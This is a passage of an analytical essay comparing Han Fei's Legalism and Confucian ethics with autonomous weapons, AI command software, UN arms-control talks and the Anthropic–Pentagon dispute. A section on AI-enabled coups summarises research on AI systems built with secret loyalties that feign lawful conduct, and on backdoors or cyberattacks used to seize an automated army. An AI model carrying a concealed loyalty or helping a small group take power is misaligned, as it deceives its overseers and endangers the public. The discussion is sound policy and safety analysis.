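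Governments seem to agree that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a statement to the UN talks in March, welcomed draft wording to that effect. ThePrint reported from the same talks that the law of war likewise puts its obligations on states and individuals, and that some participants want new rules to fill the gap in accountability they think this leaves. The philosopher Robert Sparrow described this gap in 2007, in which a weapon makes an unlawful attack that nobody expected and nobody can fairly be blamed for it. Heller thinks critics have greatly exaggerated this problem and sees no significant difference between soldiers and autonomous weapons in criminal responsibility.

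A strict Legalist could easily close the responsibility gap. Shang Yang punished a deserter's whole squad, and by the same principle a state could punish the maker, the programmer and the commander for every unlawful attack, whether or not they could have foreseen it. They would test their weapons more carefully, but they would also have a strong reason to hide faults, as the Second Emperor's messengers hid the rebellion. Criminal courts today give considerable weight to a defendant's intent, and few would accept such a rule.

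Han Fei distrusted incorruptible ministers because they might refuse an order. An autonomous weapon poses the opposite problem because it obeys anyone who controls it. The risk that soldiers would desert was one of the few checks on usurpers such as the minister who murdered his duke in Qi. Autonomous weapons would not desert, so a ruler with an army of them needs to be even surer of the people who control them.

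### Cold killing

Renic and Schwarz question whether removing emotion from killing is an improvement. They agree that angry and frightened soldiers commit atrocities, but they note that some of the worst killing in history was calm and methodical. They quote the philosopher Jonathan Glover's remark that such "cold violence" should disturb people more than rage does. Their examples include the Boer War, in which the British measured success by a weekly "bag" of people killed, captured and wounded, and the Nazi camps, where guards sorted prisoners by coloured triangles. They say autonomous weapons are not morally close to genocide, but they see a resemblance in the process, because both put people into categories and leave little room to notice an individual who doesn't belong there.

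The most useful example is the Vietnam War. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, had run the Ford Motor Company and believed that enough data could make war rational. His department measured progress by the number of enemy dead. American soldiers came under pressure to kill as many suspected enemies as possible, and treated anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothes as a potential enemy. Qin's officers had been under similar pressure to meet a quota of heads. An American medic said that the body count had wrecked "our value system".

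Renic and Schwarz use three ideas from the psychologist Herbert Kelman to explain how autonomous weapons weaken restraint. People kill more readily when an authority has approved it, when the work becomes routine, and when they stop seeing the victims as human. Renic and Schwarz think autonomous weapons make all three worse. An operator defers to a computer he doesn't fully understand, the work is split among so many people that none of them faces the whole of it, and the weapon treats its target as a pattern in data. They point to the US drone programme, where standards for choosing targets slipped as strikes became routine, even though people were still involved at every stage. Barack Obama said he had to remind those involved that "this isn't target practice".

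This argument has gaps. Its historical examples all depended on human beings, so they show what people do inside a bad system, not what machines do. A machine would remove the hatred and ambition that helped to drive those killings, but also any mercy that limited them, and nobody knows which change would matter more. Renic and Schwarz also concede that the laws of war exist because soldiers' judgement so often failed. They hold that people deserve not to be killed by something that cannot weigh their moral worth. This is a moral claim that would stand even if the machines killed fewer innocent people, though someone whose family survived because of the machine might reasonably disagree with it.

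Heller compares a machine with the soldier who breaks a good rule. One good objection is that an army may also give its soldiers a bad rule. Even if the rule in Vietnam counted people in black clothes as enemies, a soldier could still decide that an old man wearing them was a farmer and let him go. A weapon programmed with the same rule would attack him every time. Han Fei would have called the soldier's decision insubordination. The Legalist case for these weapons therefore depends on whether people write good rules for them.

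### Judgement in the official texts

Governments have not been willing to say that weapons can do without human judgement, though some have worked hard to keep the requirement vague. US Directive 3000.09, whose current version dates from January 2023, calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It also covers autonomous weapons, so it doesn't require a person to approve each target. The word "appropriate" leaves people to decide how much judgement is enough, a discretion that a Legalist would have rejected.

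In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Defense Department to update the directive within 90 days, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that summarises a *Washington Post* article. By late September the government had not published a new version.

The UN talks took place in Geneva, in a group of government experts (GGE) set up under a treaty on conventional weapons. The group's December draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under that wording, as with *quan*, the right amount of control depends on the circumstances. In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that the group had dropped an earlier demand that the effects of these weapons be adequately "predictable,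 reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for them. These requirements are close to those the Legalists set for a standard, and they are the hardest for trained systems to meet.

By August the four requirements were back, and the ICRC urged governments to keep them. But on the last day of the September session, American and Russian diplomats cut the text heavily, as 谭 relates. They removed requirements that weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and that ethics be considered when using them. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), an Indian agency's summary of the same article, adds that they forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. They made the changes in a closed meeting, with the UN's cameras off and no outside observers present. Each country brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to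 keep up. Several of the deleted provisions resembled ones in the United States' own directive.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. According to Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and attack a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Sari thinks the wording leaves it unclear which parts of a network count. One sensor may spot the target, another confirm it and a third machine fire, and the arrangement may change from one attack to the next. This makes it harder to inspect the weapon against a fixed standard, because nobody can say in advance exactly which parts make up the weapon.

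The final report kept the reference to judgement but changed the wording slightly, to "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch had wanted "human" applied to both nouns. According to a UN transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. In another UN transcript, Turkey said that the phrase creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant, direct human control over every phase of a weapon's use.

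In November the treaty's members met to decide whether to begin negotiating binding rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations and the 128 countries agreed only to keep talking until 2028. In *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, CNA (2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, and says the agreement leaves open whether future measures will be legally binding.

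## Does algorithmic command free a ruler from dependence on his generals?

Drones that never desert solve only part of the problem that concerned Han Fei. He worried less about soldiers than about the ministers and generals above them, who reported to the ruler and passed on his orders. Anyone who controlled both the reports and the orders could leave the ruler on his throne and run the state himself, as the eunuch Zhao Gao did under the Second Emperor of Qin.

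Command software seems to let a ruler bypass such people. It can show one person at the centre the whole battlefield and send that person's orders to every unit in the same form. Armies want it mainly for its speed, so treating it as a protection against disloyal ministers is an inference from Han Fei's book.

### One picture and no messengers

Command software gathers reports from satellites, drones, radars and intercepted radio traffic and puts them on one map. It marks objects that look like tanks or rocket launchers, ranks them as targets and suggests which unit should attack each one. Once somebody approves, it passes on the order, and drone video of the result goes back into the system. Some Chinese military writers expect it to follow the state of every unit and weapon in real time and to predict how a commander's plan will turn out. Takagi (2025), a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense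 Force, surveys their views in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (The PLA is the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces.)

Such a system could have prevented some of Qin's troubles. The Second Emperor's messengers were afraid to tell him about the rebellion, but drone video would still have shown him the rebel army. An order that reaches every unit directly also gives a general fewer chances to delay or soften it.

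The map would have helped much less against the chief ministers whom Han Fei accused of using Qin's wars to enlarge their own estates. Everyone at court knew where the army was, but the king needed to know why his minister had chosen a war, which a map can't show.

Engineers also decide what the map shows by choosing which sensors feed it, what counts as a target, and how confident the software must be before it marks one. A ruler who looks only at the screen can't see what these choices have left out. Whoever controlled the settings would have much the same power as Zhao Gao, who controlled access to the emperor.

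The enemy also lies, and some writers in Takagi's survey warn that camouflage and deception mix false data with true, and that an enemy could contaminate the data a system learns from. When each general relies on his own scouts, a trick may fool one general and not the next, but if every unit works from a single picture, the same false report misleads them all.

### Seizing power with fewer people

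People who overthrow rulers have needed cooperation as much as rulers have. A coup normally needs soldiers to occupy buildings, officers to send them there, and officials who go on working the next morning, and it fails if enough of them refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. If AI systems could do these people's work, a small group or even one person could take power without persuading many others.

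"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways AI might help a small group seize power. A head of government could openly replace officers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The leaders of an AI company could build systems with a secret loyalty to themselves. Or a few people could keep the most powerful systems for their own use, and so outdo everyone else at planning, persuasion and hacking.

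*AI-Enabled Coups* compares a secretly loyal system with a human spy, in a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces. The system might pretend to put the law and the good of society first while advancing the interests of a few people. Because developers can copy software, a handful of compromised systems could produce a whole disloyal workforce, whereas a treacherous minister in Qi or Song had to recruit his helpers one at a time.

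*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that outsiders could take over an automated army through political subversion, a hidden backdoor or a cyberattack. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that, even without a plot, a government could gradually come to rely on a company's AI for its most important strategic work until the company held powers that had belonged to the state.

The argument depends on AI being able to replace many people, and no army is close to that. Soldiers still fuel, load and repair the machines. But a plotter doesn't need to replace everyone, because each job that software takes over removes someone who might have refused. Watching, planning and giving orders are probably easier to automate than guarding a palace.

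Han Fei would have liked a ruler to control an automated army, but he would have feared anyone else controlling it. Tian Chang needed gifts of grain to win over the people of Qi, but a minister with such an army could do without their support.

*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends rules against using AI systems for coups, audits that look for secret loyalties, and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. The last is close to Han Fei's advice to stop officials from forming cliques. The audits raise a problem he never solved, because a ruler who can't examine the software himself has to trust the people who examine it for him.

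### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in the United States shows how an army's dependence can move to the company that trains its software. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for military users allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

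In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Pentagon, told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be.

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Amodei refused. DW reported him as saying that the threats contradicted each other because they treated Claude as both a danger to national security and essential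 to it. The Pentagon said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Within hours, OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made its own deal with the Pentagon (Huamani 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*).

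The government's case rested on Anthropic's control over Claude. Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, so the department would be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about using Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, argued that a supplier's power to withhold or alter a critical technology is a risk even if the supplier has no wish to sabotage anything. It also thinks decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and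 the public.

Anthropic said that it had never sought such control. Amodei agreed that the department makes military decisions and said that the company had never objected to a particular operation. He had also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The designations relied on two different laws, and the courts have reached different results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She found it undisputed that once the department has installed Claude, Anthropic cannot see how the department uses it, change it or shut it down. The model does not change by itself. To update it, the company has to train a replacement, which the department tests before using. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin also noted that on 4 March, the day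 after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about their contract negotiations to say "we are very close here".

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a broader law passed in 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that the company's intentions were noble, but wrote that the law's definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The court answered the point that Anthropic could not reach an installed model by saying that the company shapes every new version through training, and that the department can't rely on systems "trapped in amber". It also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Lin had considered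 one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deception and subversion, and that Congress had not meant it to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In November Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree, because it has reversed several panels that sided with the executive.

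Lin's findings and Katsas's answer are both right about the department's dependence on Anthropic. Once the department has installed a model, its maker has less control over it than a general has over his troops. Anthropic cannot recall a copy of Claude the way Zhang Han could surrender Qin's army in a day. But when the department wants a better model next year, it will have to go back to a company that can train one. A supplier's refusal comes more slowly and with more warning than a general's, though the supplier may be harder to replace.

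Han Fei, who distrusted ministers who acted on principle, would have recognised some of this. Katsas's test also ignores motives. But Anthropic could sue the government and win in one court, whereas Han Fei's scheme provided no way to tell the ruler that he was wrong.

The best argument for the government is that elected officials should decide how the army fights, even if the company's limits are wise, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a company. This argument has little to do with Han Fei. Anthropic could reply that refusing to sell something for one purpose isn't a veto, and OpenAI's deal on the same day supports that reply. It would be much weaker if only one or two companies could build such systems and none would sell them for that purpose.

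### The strike on Minab

The day after Trump's order, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. American forces used Maven, a targeting system that Palantir runs. The Pentagon had started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Google, an early contractor, left after thousands of its employees protested, so the government had already lost one supplier over military use of AI before Anthropic refused its terms.

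*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (*Newsweek*, 2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. During the war, a strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by late November.

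Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) in *Outlook India*. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web reported that Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know whether Claude had played any part in the strike. The military also says that humans make the final calls in the war in general, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

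More than one of these explanations could be true. If the intelligence was out of date, the software may have worked as its makers intended and still helped send a missile to a school. Palantir's statement could then be true without settling whether commanders had relied on Maven too much. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders can't tell how much each cause contributed.

It is also unclear what a final human decision involved. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many people must have shared the work, and they had probably prepared some targets long before, so each target may have received far more attention than that. But the figure gives some idea of the pressure on anyone who wanted to stop and check a building's current use.

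If the reports about old intelligence are right, the strike also shows that the new middlemen are the analysts who keep Maven's data up to date. Somebody needed to notice that the site had changed and correct the record. A commander using Maven depends on these analysts as Han Fei's ruler depended on ministers for reports of results, and the analysts can cause a disaster even if they are loyal.

### Who takes the blame

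Han Fei's ruler left the blame for failures to his ministers, and command software could give a leader something else to blame. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter published by an American defence institute in Hawaii, Filler calls this use of a machine's output "moral insulation". In Filler's account, layers of calculation and confidence scores come between a leader and a killing, and the leader comes to feel that a technical process authorised it.

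According to Filler, the blame that remains tends to move downwards. Senior leaders can plead that they lacked knowledge or control, while the operators who approved the machine's suggestions are liable, even if they had no practical chance to intervene. This is close to Han Fei's arrangement, but Han Fei's ruler shifts the blame on purpose, whereas Filler worries about leaders who sincerely believe that the computer left them no choice. If a system predicts an enemy attack with high confidence, they may feel they have to strike first.

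A ruler can also blame a program more safely than a minister or a general, who may change sides to escape punishment. Software cannot resent being blamed, and what really happened stays hidden unless somebody reads its records. A ruler who cared only about his own safety might see this as an improvement. But blaming the software gives his commanders little reason to find out what they did wrong.

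Filler rejects the idea that AI itself creates a gap in responsibility. A navy holds a captain responsible for a collision that happens while she is asleep, because responsibility follows authority, and the same principle covers a commander who authorises a weapon. Software could even make leaders easier to hold to account by logging what a commander saw and which options the commander rejected, but only if someone the leaders don't control can read the log. Han Fei would have liked such a log for ministers, but it would also record the ruler's own choices, and the ruler's reputation depended on keeping those secret.

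The chapter does not argue against military AI. Filler also blames a commander who refuses a more precise system and so kills civilians whom it would have spared. He wants commanders to understand when a system fails before they rely on it, and wants armies to put the obstacles early, in testing and authorisation, because a person may have no time to stop an attack at the last second. This is sensible, though it is hard for a commander to explain a trained model that even its makers can explain only in part. The chapter relies more on argument and historical parallels than on measurements of how commanders treat a machine's advice.

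### Chinese writing on AI in command

Chinese military writers have discussed how much of a commander's job AI could take over. Takagi read all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that the *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' official newspaper, published in 2023. Of these, 132 discussed the military use of AI. Forty dealt with decision-making, compared with 27 on unmanned weapons.

Some writers expect AI to enter command in three stages. First, a commander asks a language model about similar past wars. Next, the model uses the commander's guidance to draft plans for reconnaissance, firing and eventually a whole operation. Finally, AI takes part in everything from planning to combat and dominates battlefield decisions. Those who think this is likely point out that AI has already outperformed most people on difficult examinations. They expect that AI could surpass most commanders, and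 that in time only another AI could defeat it.

Other articles say that AI has no ethics or empathy, might escape control and kill innocent people, and should have a human supervising it. They predict that humans will remain the decisive factor in war at least until the "technological singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI overtakes human intelligence, so this assurance may be temporary. Their warnings about enemy deception still hold, but some of their technical doubts are outdated. They claim that ChatGPT could give only random answers on military matters outside its training data, and models have improved enormously since 2023.

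Takagi concludes that the PLA knows the risks of AI and is betting on it anyway, and he compares the PLA to the air-power theorists of the 1920s, who thought that bombing alone could win wars. His survey covers one year of a single newspaper, whose contributors disagree with each other. It is therefore better evidence of what Chinese officers are allowed to discuss than of what the army will do.

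China's government also publicly insists on human control. In March 2026 Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesman, responded to reports that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of American companies' AI. According to The Truth International's *Beijing raises ethical concerns over battlefield algorithms*, he called for "human primacy" and said that letting algorithms decide who lives and dies could erode accountability in war. A few weeks later, *Do we want a world in which algorithms hold the trigger?* (Li, 2026), an opinion piece in the state newspaper *China Daily*, praised Anthropic for setting limits and called for a binding treaty.

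Criticising a rival is easy, and both statements used the Anthropic dispute to embarrass Washington. Jiang's words do not specify how closely a person must supervise a weapon, and human primacy might be compatible with the third stage if a human set the aims and AI decided the rest. Still, a public commitment gives other governments something to hold China to.

Mao is a nearer source for "human primacy" than Confucius. He wrote in 1938 that people, not things, decide wars, and the idea has been part of Chinese military doctrine ever since. He also insisted that the Communist Party must command the army, so the humans given primacy are presumably those under the Party's command.

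Takagi's list of uses does not include catching disloyal officers. China's leaders certainly worry about disloyalty. In October 2025 the Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that commands the armed forces. But it used investigators and party discipline, which were available to rulers long before computers.

### A resemblance is not a cause

Commentators have likened another Chinese policy, the social credit system, to Han Fei's two handles. The system is a collection of official records, blacklists and rewards for companies and individuals. Its best-known part is a list of people who ignore court judgments, and being on it can stop them from buying plane or high-speed rail tickets. The likeness is real in that the state rewards and punishes people by published standards, without asking anyone to judge their characters.

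The comparison between social credit and Legalism has limits. Han Fei wanted the ruler to control both reward and punishment himself and to use them above all on ministers, while many separate agencies and courts run social credit and apply it to the public. Publishing the names of people who don't pay their debts also relies partly on shame, which Confucius thought punishments could not teach. The government's 2014 plan for the system aimed to make the whole society more honest in outlook, which Han Fei would have thought pointless because he expected people to stay selfish.

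Straton Papagianneas, who studies China's automated courts, traces the enthusiasm for automated government to Marxism-Leninism. This fits the doctrine that society develops according to laws a scientifically minded party can discover and use. With better data and computers, the party should then be able to steer society better. From the late 1970s the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen promoted systems engineering, the methods he had used to manage weapons programmes, as a way to run all of society. Historians can follow the idea from one person and institution to the next.

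It is harder to show that Legalism is the cause. Xi Jinping has quoted Han Fei's saying that a state is strong when those who uphold the law are strong, but he also quotes Confucius, and he may use such quotations only to decorate policies he wanted for other reasons. The case for Legalism would be stronger if officials had drawn their plans from the *Han Feizi*, or if China had adopted kinds of control that states without a Legalist past had not.

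The American evidence counts against explaining these choices by a country's philosophical tradition. The Pentagon built a system that gives commanders one picture of the battlefield, and it punished a supplier that would not promise to allow every lawful use of its product. Han Fei would have understood both decisions, but nobody thinks he influenced them. Governments that command large armies through people they can't fully trust may adopt similar measures regardless of their philosophical traditions.

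## What would rule by virtue require of automated force?

Confucians and Legalists wrote mainly about how a ruler should govern his own people, so the Confucian argument has the most force where an army or a police force uses machines on people it also claims to govern. An army that fires on an enemy tank isn't asking the crew to accept its authority, so a Confucian could hardly fault the weapon for failing to win their acceptance. Renic and Schwarz's objection that a machine can't weigh the worth of the person it kills would cover the tank crew too, but it concerns what every human being deserves and has little to do with legitimacy.

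In 314 BCE King Xuan of Qi, the king who spared the ox, invaded the neighbouring state of Yan, whose king had caused a civil war by giving away his throne. Mencius told King Xuan to annex Yan only if its people would be pleased (*Mencius* 1B10). He said they had welcomed the army with food and drink because they hoped it would rescue them, and would turn to someone else if it made their suffering worse. The army went on to kill people, destroy ancestral temples and carry off sacred vessels. Mencius urged the king to free the prisoners, leave the vessels where they were, consult the people of Yan about a new ruler, and go home (1B11), but the king stayed too long and Yan rebelled.

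The political theorist Sungmoon Kim doubts that classical Confucian theory of war can be applied to modern politics. The *Mencius* gives grounds for caution, since it defines a punitive war as one in which a superior punishes an inferior, and says that states of equal rank do not punish each other (7B2). This assumes a Son of Heaven whom every state recognises, and a modern government that claimed such a position would be dangerous. Mencius's test of a just annexation is also easy to abuse, because an invader can stage a welcome. His advice on how to treat people already under an army's control depends much less on the old order of kings and lords.

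### An automated checkpoint

Suppose an army has occupied a valley and put an armed machine on the only bridge. Drivers must stop at a painted line, switch off the engine and wait while sensors check the car for weapons. If the sensors find nothing, the barrier rises. If a car crosses the line and keeps coming, the machine fires. One wet evening, mud covers the line, and a farmer taking his sick father to hospital drives over it.

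Confucius called it cruelty to execute people without having instructed them (*Analects* 20.2), so a Confucian would want to know whether anyone had taught the farmer the rule. The army could easily have told him about it with signs, and the machine could have repeated the instructions in his own language, which many foreign soldiers could not do. That would satisfy a Legalist, but instruction in Confucius's sense would also have to bring the people of the valley to see the rule as right. This is hard for an occupier, since they never agreed that he should control the bridge. The army could at least follow Mencius's advice about Yan and consult them about the opening hours and the procedure.

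Mencius would also have looked at how the rule affected people's livelihood. If their fields lie across the bridge and the barrier closes at dusk during the harvest, the army has given them a reason to break the rule. Shooting them for it would be close to what he called setting a trap.

A machine can warn drivers with lights, a loudspeaker and shots in the air, and it doesn't tire. It can also wait longer than a soldier before firing. A soldier facing a car that won't stop has a few seconds to guess whether it carries a bomb, and he may die if he guesses wrong. If nobody is standing at the barrier and the car explodes, the army may lose only a machine and a barrier. Setting the machine to fire as quickly as a frightened soldier would give up the best reason for automating the checkpoint.

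If the machine keeps the barrier shut, the farmer can call an officer, who may open it for a sick man. This discretion, *quan*, requires an officer who is awake, understands the farmer and has the authority to let him through. If the machine shoots him, any appeal comes too late. The requirement that he be able to appeal therefore counts heavily against letting the machine fire, and much less against letting it work the barrier.

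Rule by virtue also requires someone to answer for a death. When Yan rebelled, King Xuan said that he was very ashamed to face Mencius (2B9). A courtier tried to excuse the king by pointing out that even the Duke of Zhou had made mistakes. Mencius replied that the gentlemen of old corrected their mistakes where everyone could see, while those of his own day persisted in them and found excuses. A machine can't be ashamed, even if it prints an apology, but the officer who set its rule can. He could go to the farmer's house, admit that mud had covered the line, and change the rule. If he said only that the system had worked within its limits, he would be making excuses as the courtier did.

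Soldiers at a checkpoint could fail on all of these points, since they may not speak the language, may shoot out of fear, and may serve an army that never admits a mistake. Automation makes it easier to warn people properly, but it can also move the officer who might feel ashamed far from the bridge.

### Rules for a Confucian robot

Some philosophers and engineers have proposed building Confucian ideas into the machine itself. JeeLoo Liu's *Confucian Robotic Ethics* (2023) turns virtues taken mainly from the *Analects* into seven rules for robots in general.

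| Virtue | What the robot must do |
|---|---|
| Loyalty | Fulfil its assigned role, first and foremost |
| Reciprocity | Avoid doing to people what they would least want, when it has other options |
| Trustworthiness | Speak and act in a trustworthy way |
| Righteousness | Assess each situation flexibly and choose the most appropriate action |
| Humility | Be humble in speech and manner |
| Respectfulness | Respect its task and the person it is talking to |
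| Benevolence (*ren*) | Help people to improve morally, unless this breaks the rules on loyalty or reciprocity, and refuse to help with projects that would bring out the evil in them |

Liu reads loyalty in the *Analects* as loyalty to a role rather than to a superior. Confucius said that a man who doesn't hold an office should not meddle in its affairs (8.14), and Liu thinks the same limit would suit a machine that might become very powerful. Han Fei would have agreed, since he defended punishing the keeper of the hat for overstepping his office. Liu's rule on reciprocity comes from Confucius's advice not to impose on others what you would not wish for yourself (15.24). A robot has no wishes, so Liu would give it a ranking of what people most want to avoid.

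Liu tests the rules on a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Liu's robot would divert the trolley if it were the driver but do nothing if it were a passer-by. In either role, it would never push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. Liu contrasts this with Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. In experiments by the roboticist Alan Winfield and colleagues, a robot that followed a similar rule had to stop other robots, standing in for humans, from falling into a hole. It could save one "human", but with two, it dithered in almost half the trials and let both fall.

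A preference for inaction would suit the checkpoint, because the machine would hold its fire in uncertain cases. It helps less with the barrier, because keeping a gate shut is also a kind of inaction, and the farmer's father could die behind it.

Liu doesn't fully settle what a robot should do when its assigned role is itself wrong. The benevolence rule requires it to refuse to take part in evil projects, but the loyalty rule comes first, and Liu says that no other decision may violate the robot's duty. A machine assigned to starve the valley by closing the bridge would receive conflicting instructions. Liu also suggests that people may rank radical injustice as worse than physical harm, so robots might conceivably join a revolt against it, and an occupying army would not knowingly buy a machine that might do so.

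Liu leaves out filial piety, children's devotion to their parents, because a robot especially devoted to its designers could be very dangerous. The omission is sensible because secretly loyal AI systems could be used in a coup.

An army that adopted these rules would give each robot one narrow job, make it polite, and have it hold back whenever it had a less harmful option. The rule on righteousness would be much harder to adopt because it requires the robot to do whatever is most appropriate, which restates the problem of *quan* without solving it.

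### A machine that objects to orders

Confucius expected a loyal minister to tell his ruler when the ruler was wrong. Zhu, Williams and Wen (2019), in *Confucian Robot Ethics*, apply this to robots. They begin with the Confucian idea that relationships such as father and son, or ruler and minister, carry duties, and that people become good by fulfilling those duties. They argue that designers should therefore decide what role a robot has among the people around it. If its role is that of a friend, it should give them honest criticism. They also want designers to consider how working with the robot every day shapes a person's character.

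Zhu and colleagues have tested different ways for a robot to refuse a bad request. If a student asks a robot instructor to help him cheat, it can reply, "Wouldn't that be cheating?" or "Would a good instructor do that?" The first reply appeals to a rule, and the second to the robot's role. In preliminary results, people who heard the role-based replies thought the robot filled its role better. The researchers found no sign that these replies made people reflect more on their own conduct, the effect a Confucian would care about most. They suspect that their experiments did not take enough account of culture, context and time.

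Suppose somebody throws stones at the automated checkpoint, and an officer orders it to close the bridge for a week. A machine designed this way could ask him whether a good officer would punish the whole valley. He could overrule it, but the system could record the question for his superiors. Armies might tolerate this more readily than a refusal, given how the Pentagon reacted to Anthropic's limits on Claude. The early results give little reason to expect the officer to change his mind. The proposal also deals mainly with the robot's human teammates, rather than with people such as a farmer stopped at the barrier.

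### Weapons with good habits

Don Howard's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, adapted from a 2022 journal article, argues that autonomous weapons should learn good habits. It draws on virtue ethics and doesn't mention Confucius, but this training comes close to what Xunzi expected ritual to do for people.

Howard starts from Ronald Arkin's argument that a weapon need only behave better than the average soldier. Arkin's design includes a component that blocks the weapon from firing unless the law of war and the mission's rules are satisfied. In October 2015 American forces attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Howard thinks a drone built to Arkin's design would not have fired on the hospital by itself, because its rules would have included the coordinates of protected sites. A person could have overridden it, but only after a warning that the attack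 might be a war crime. This is plausible if somebody had entered the right coordinates. The reported intelligence failure behind the strike on the school in Minab suggests how much depends on accurate coordinates.

Rules can't cover every case, so Howard and others want to add neural networks that learn moral responses from experience, much as children do. Arkin objects that nobody could predict such a system's choices or get it to justify them. Howard replies that people are unpredictable too and often invent their reasons afterwards, so it is unfair to demand more of robots. He adds that researchers are making progress on explaining what such systems do.

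The reply is partly fair. But people come to trust a soldier's habits by living alongside him, and an army can dismiss one bad soldier and keep the rest. Howard values moral diversity among robots because people learn from each other's differences, but a thousand copies of one weapon would have no such diversity.

Under Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, states must already check whether a new weapon would break international law. Howard's most practical proposal is to add detailed standards for each kind of autonomous weapon. Britain's Brimstone missile can choose its own targets within a set area, so it must be able to tell a tank from a passenger car. An automated sentry at a checkpoint would need to make much finer distinctions. States could keep their designs secret but would have to show in realistic trials that the weapon meets the standard. They might then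 file a certificate with the UN or the Red Cross. The machine on the bridge would have to be tested with muddy lines, failing brakes and panicking families before any farmer drove up to it.

Howard admits that some states treat these reviews as a formality, that few say they carry them out regularly, and that a government can avoid a review by calling a new weapon a modified old one. He prefers reviews to a ban because he thinks the major powers would never accept a ban, and recent events support him on that point. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused even the word "negotiate" at the UN conference in November 2026. The states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open.

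But Howard also suggested that a UN expert group could write the new standards, which looks unlikely after the cuts American and Russian diplomats made in September. Governments that wanted Howard's standards would probably each have to adopt them separately.

### Good values or good rules

A 2020 online exchange about AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) restated the old dispute. In *Confucianism in AI Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the researcher John Wentworth imagines a company that chooses its managers by tests. Before long, the candidates who do best are those who have learned to game the tests. The Confucian answer, in Wentworth's deliberately simplified version, is that candidates should be virtuous and not do this, while the Legalist answer is to design better tests.

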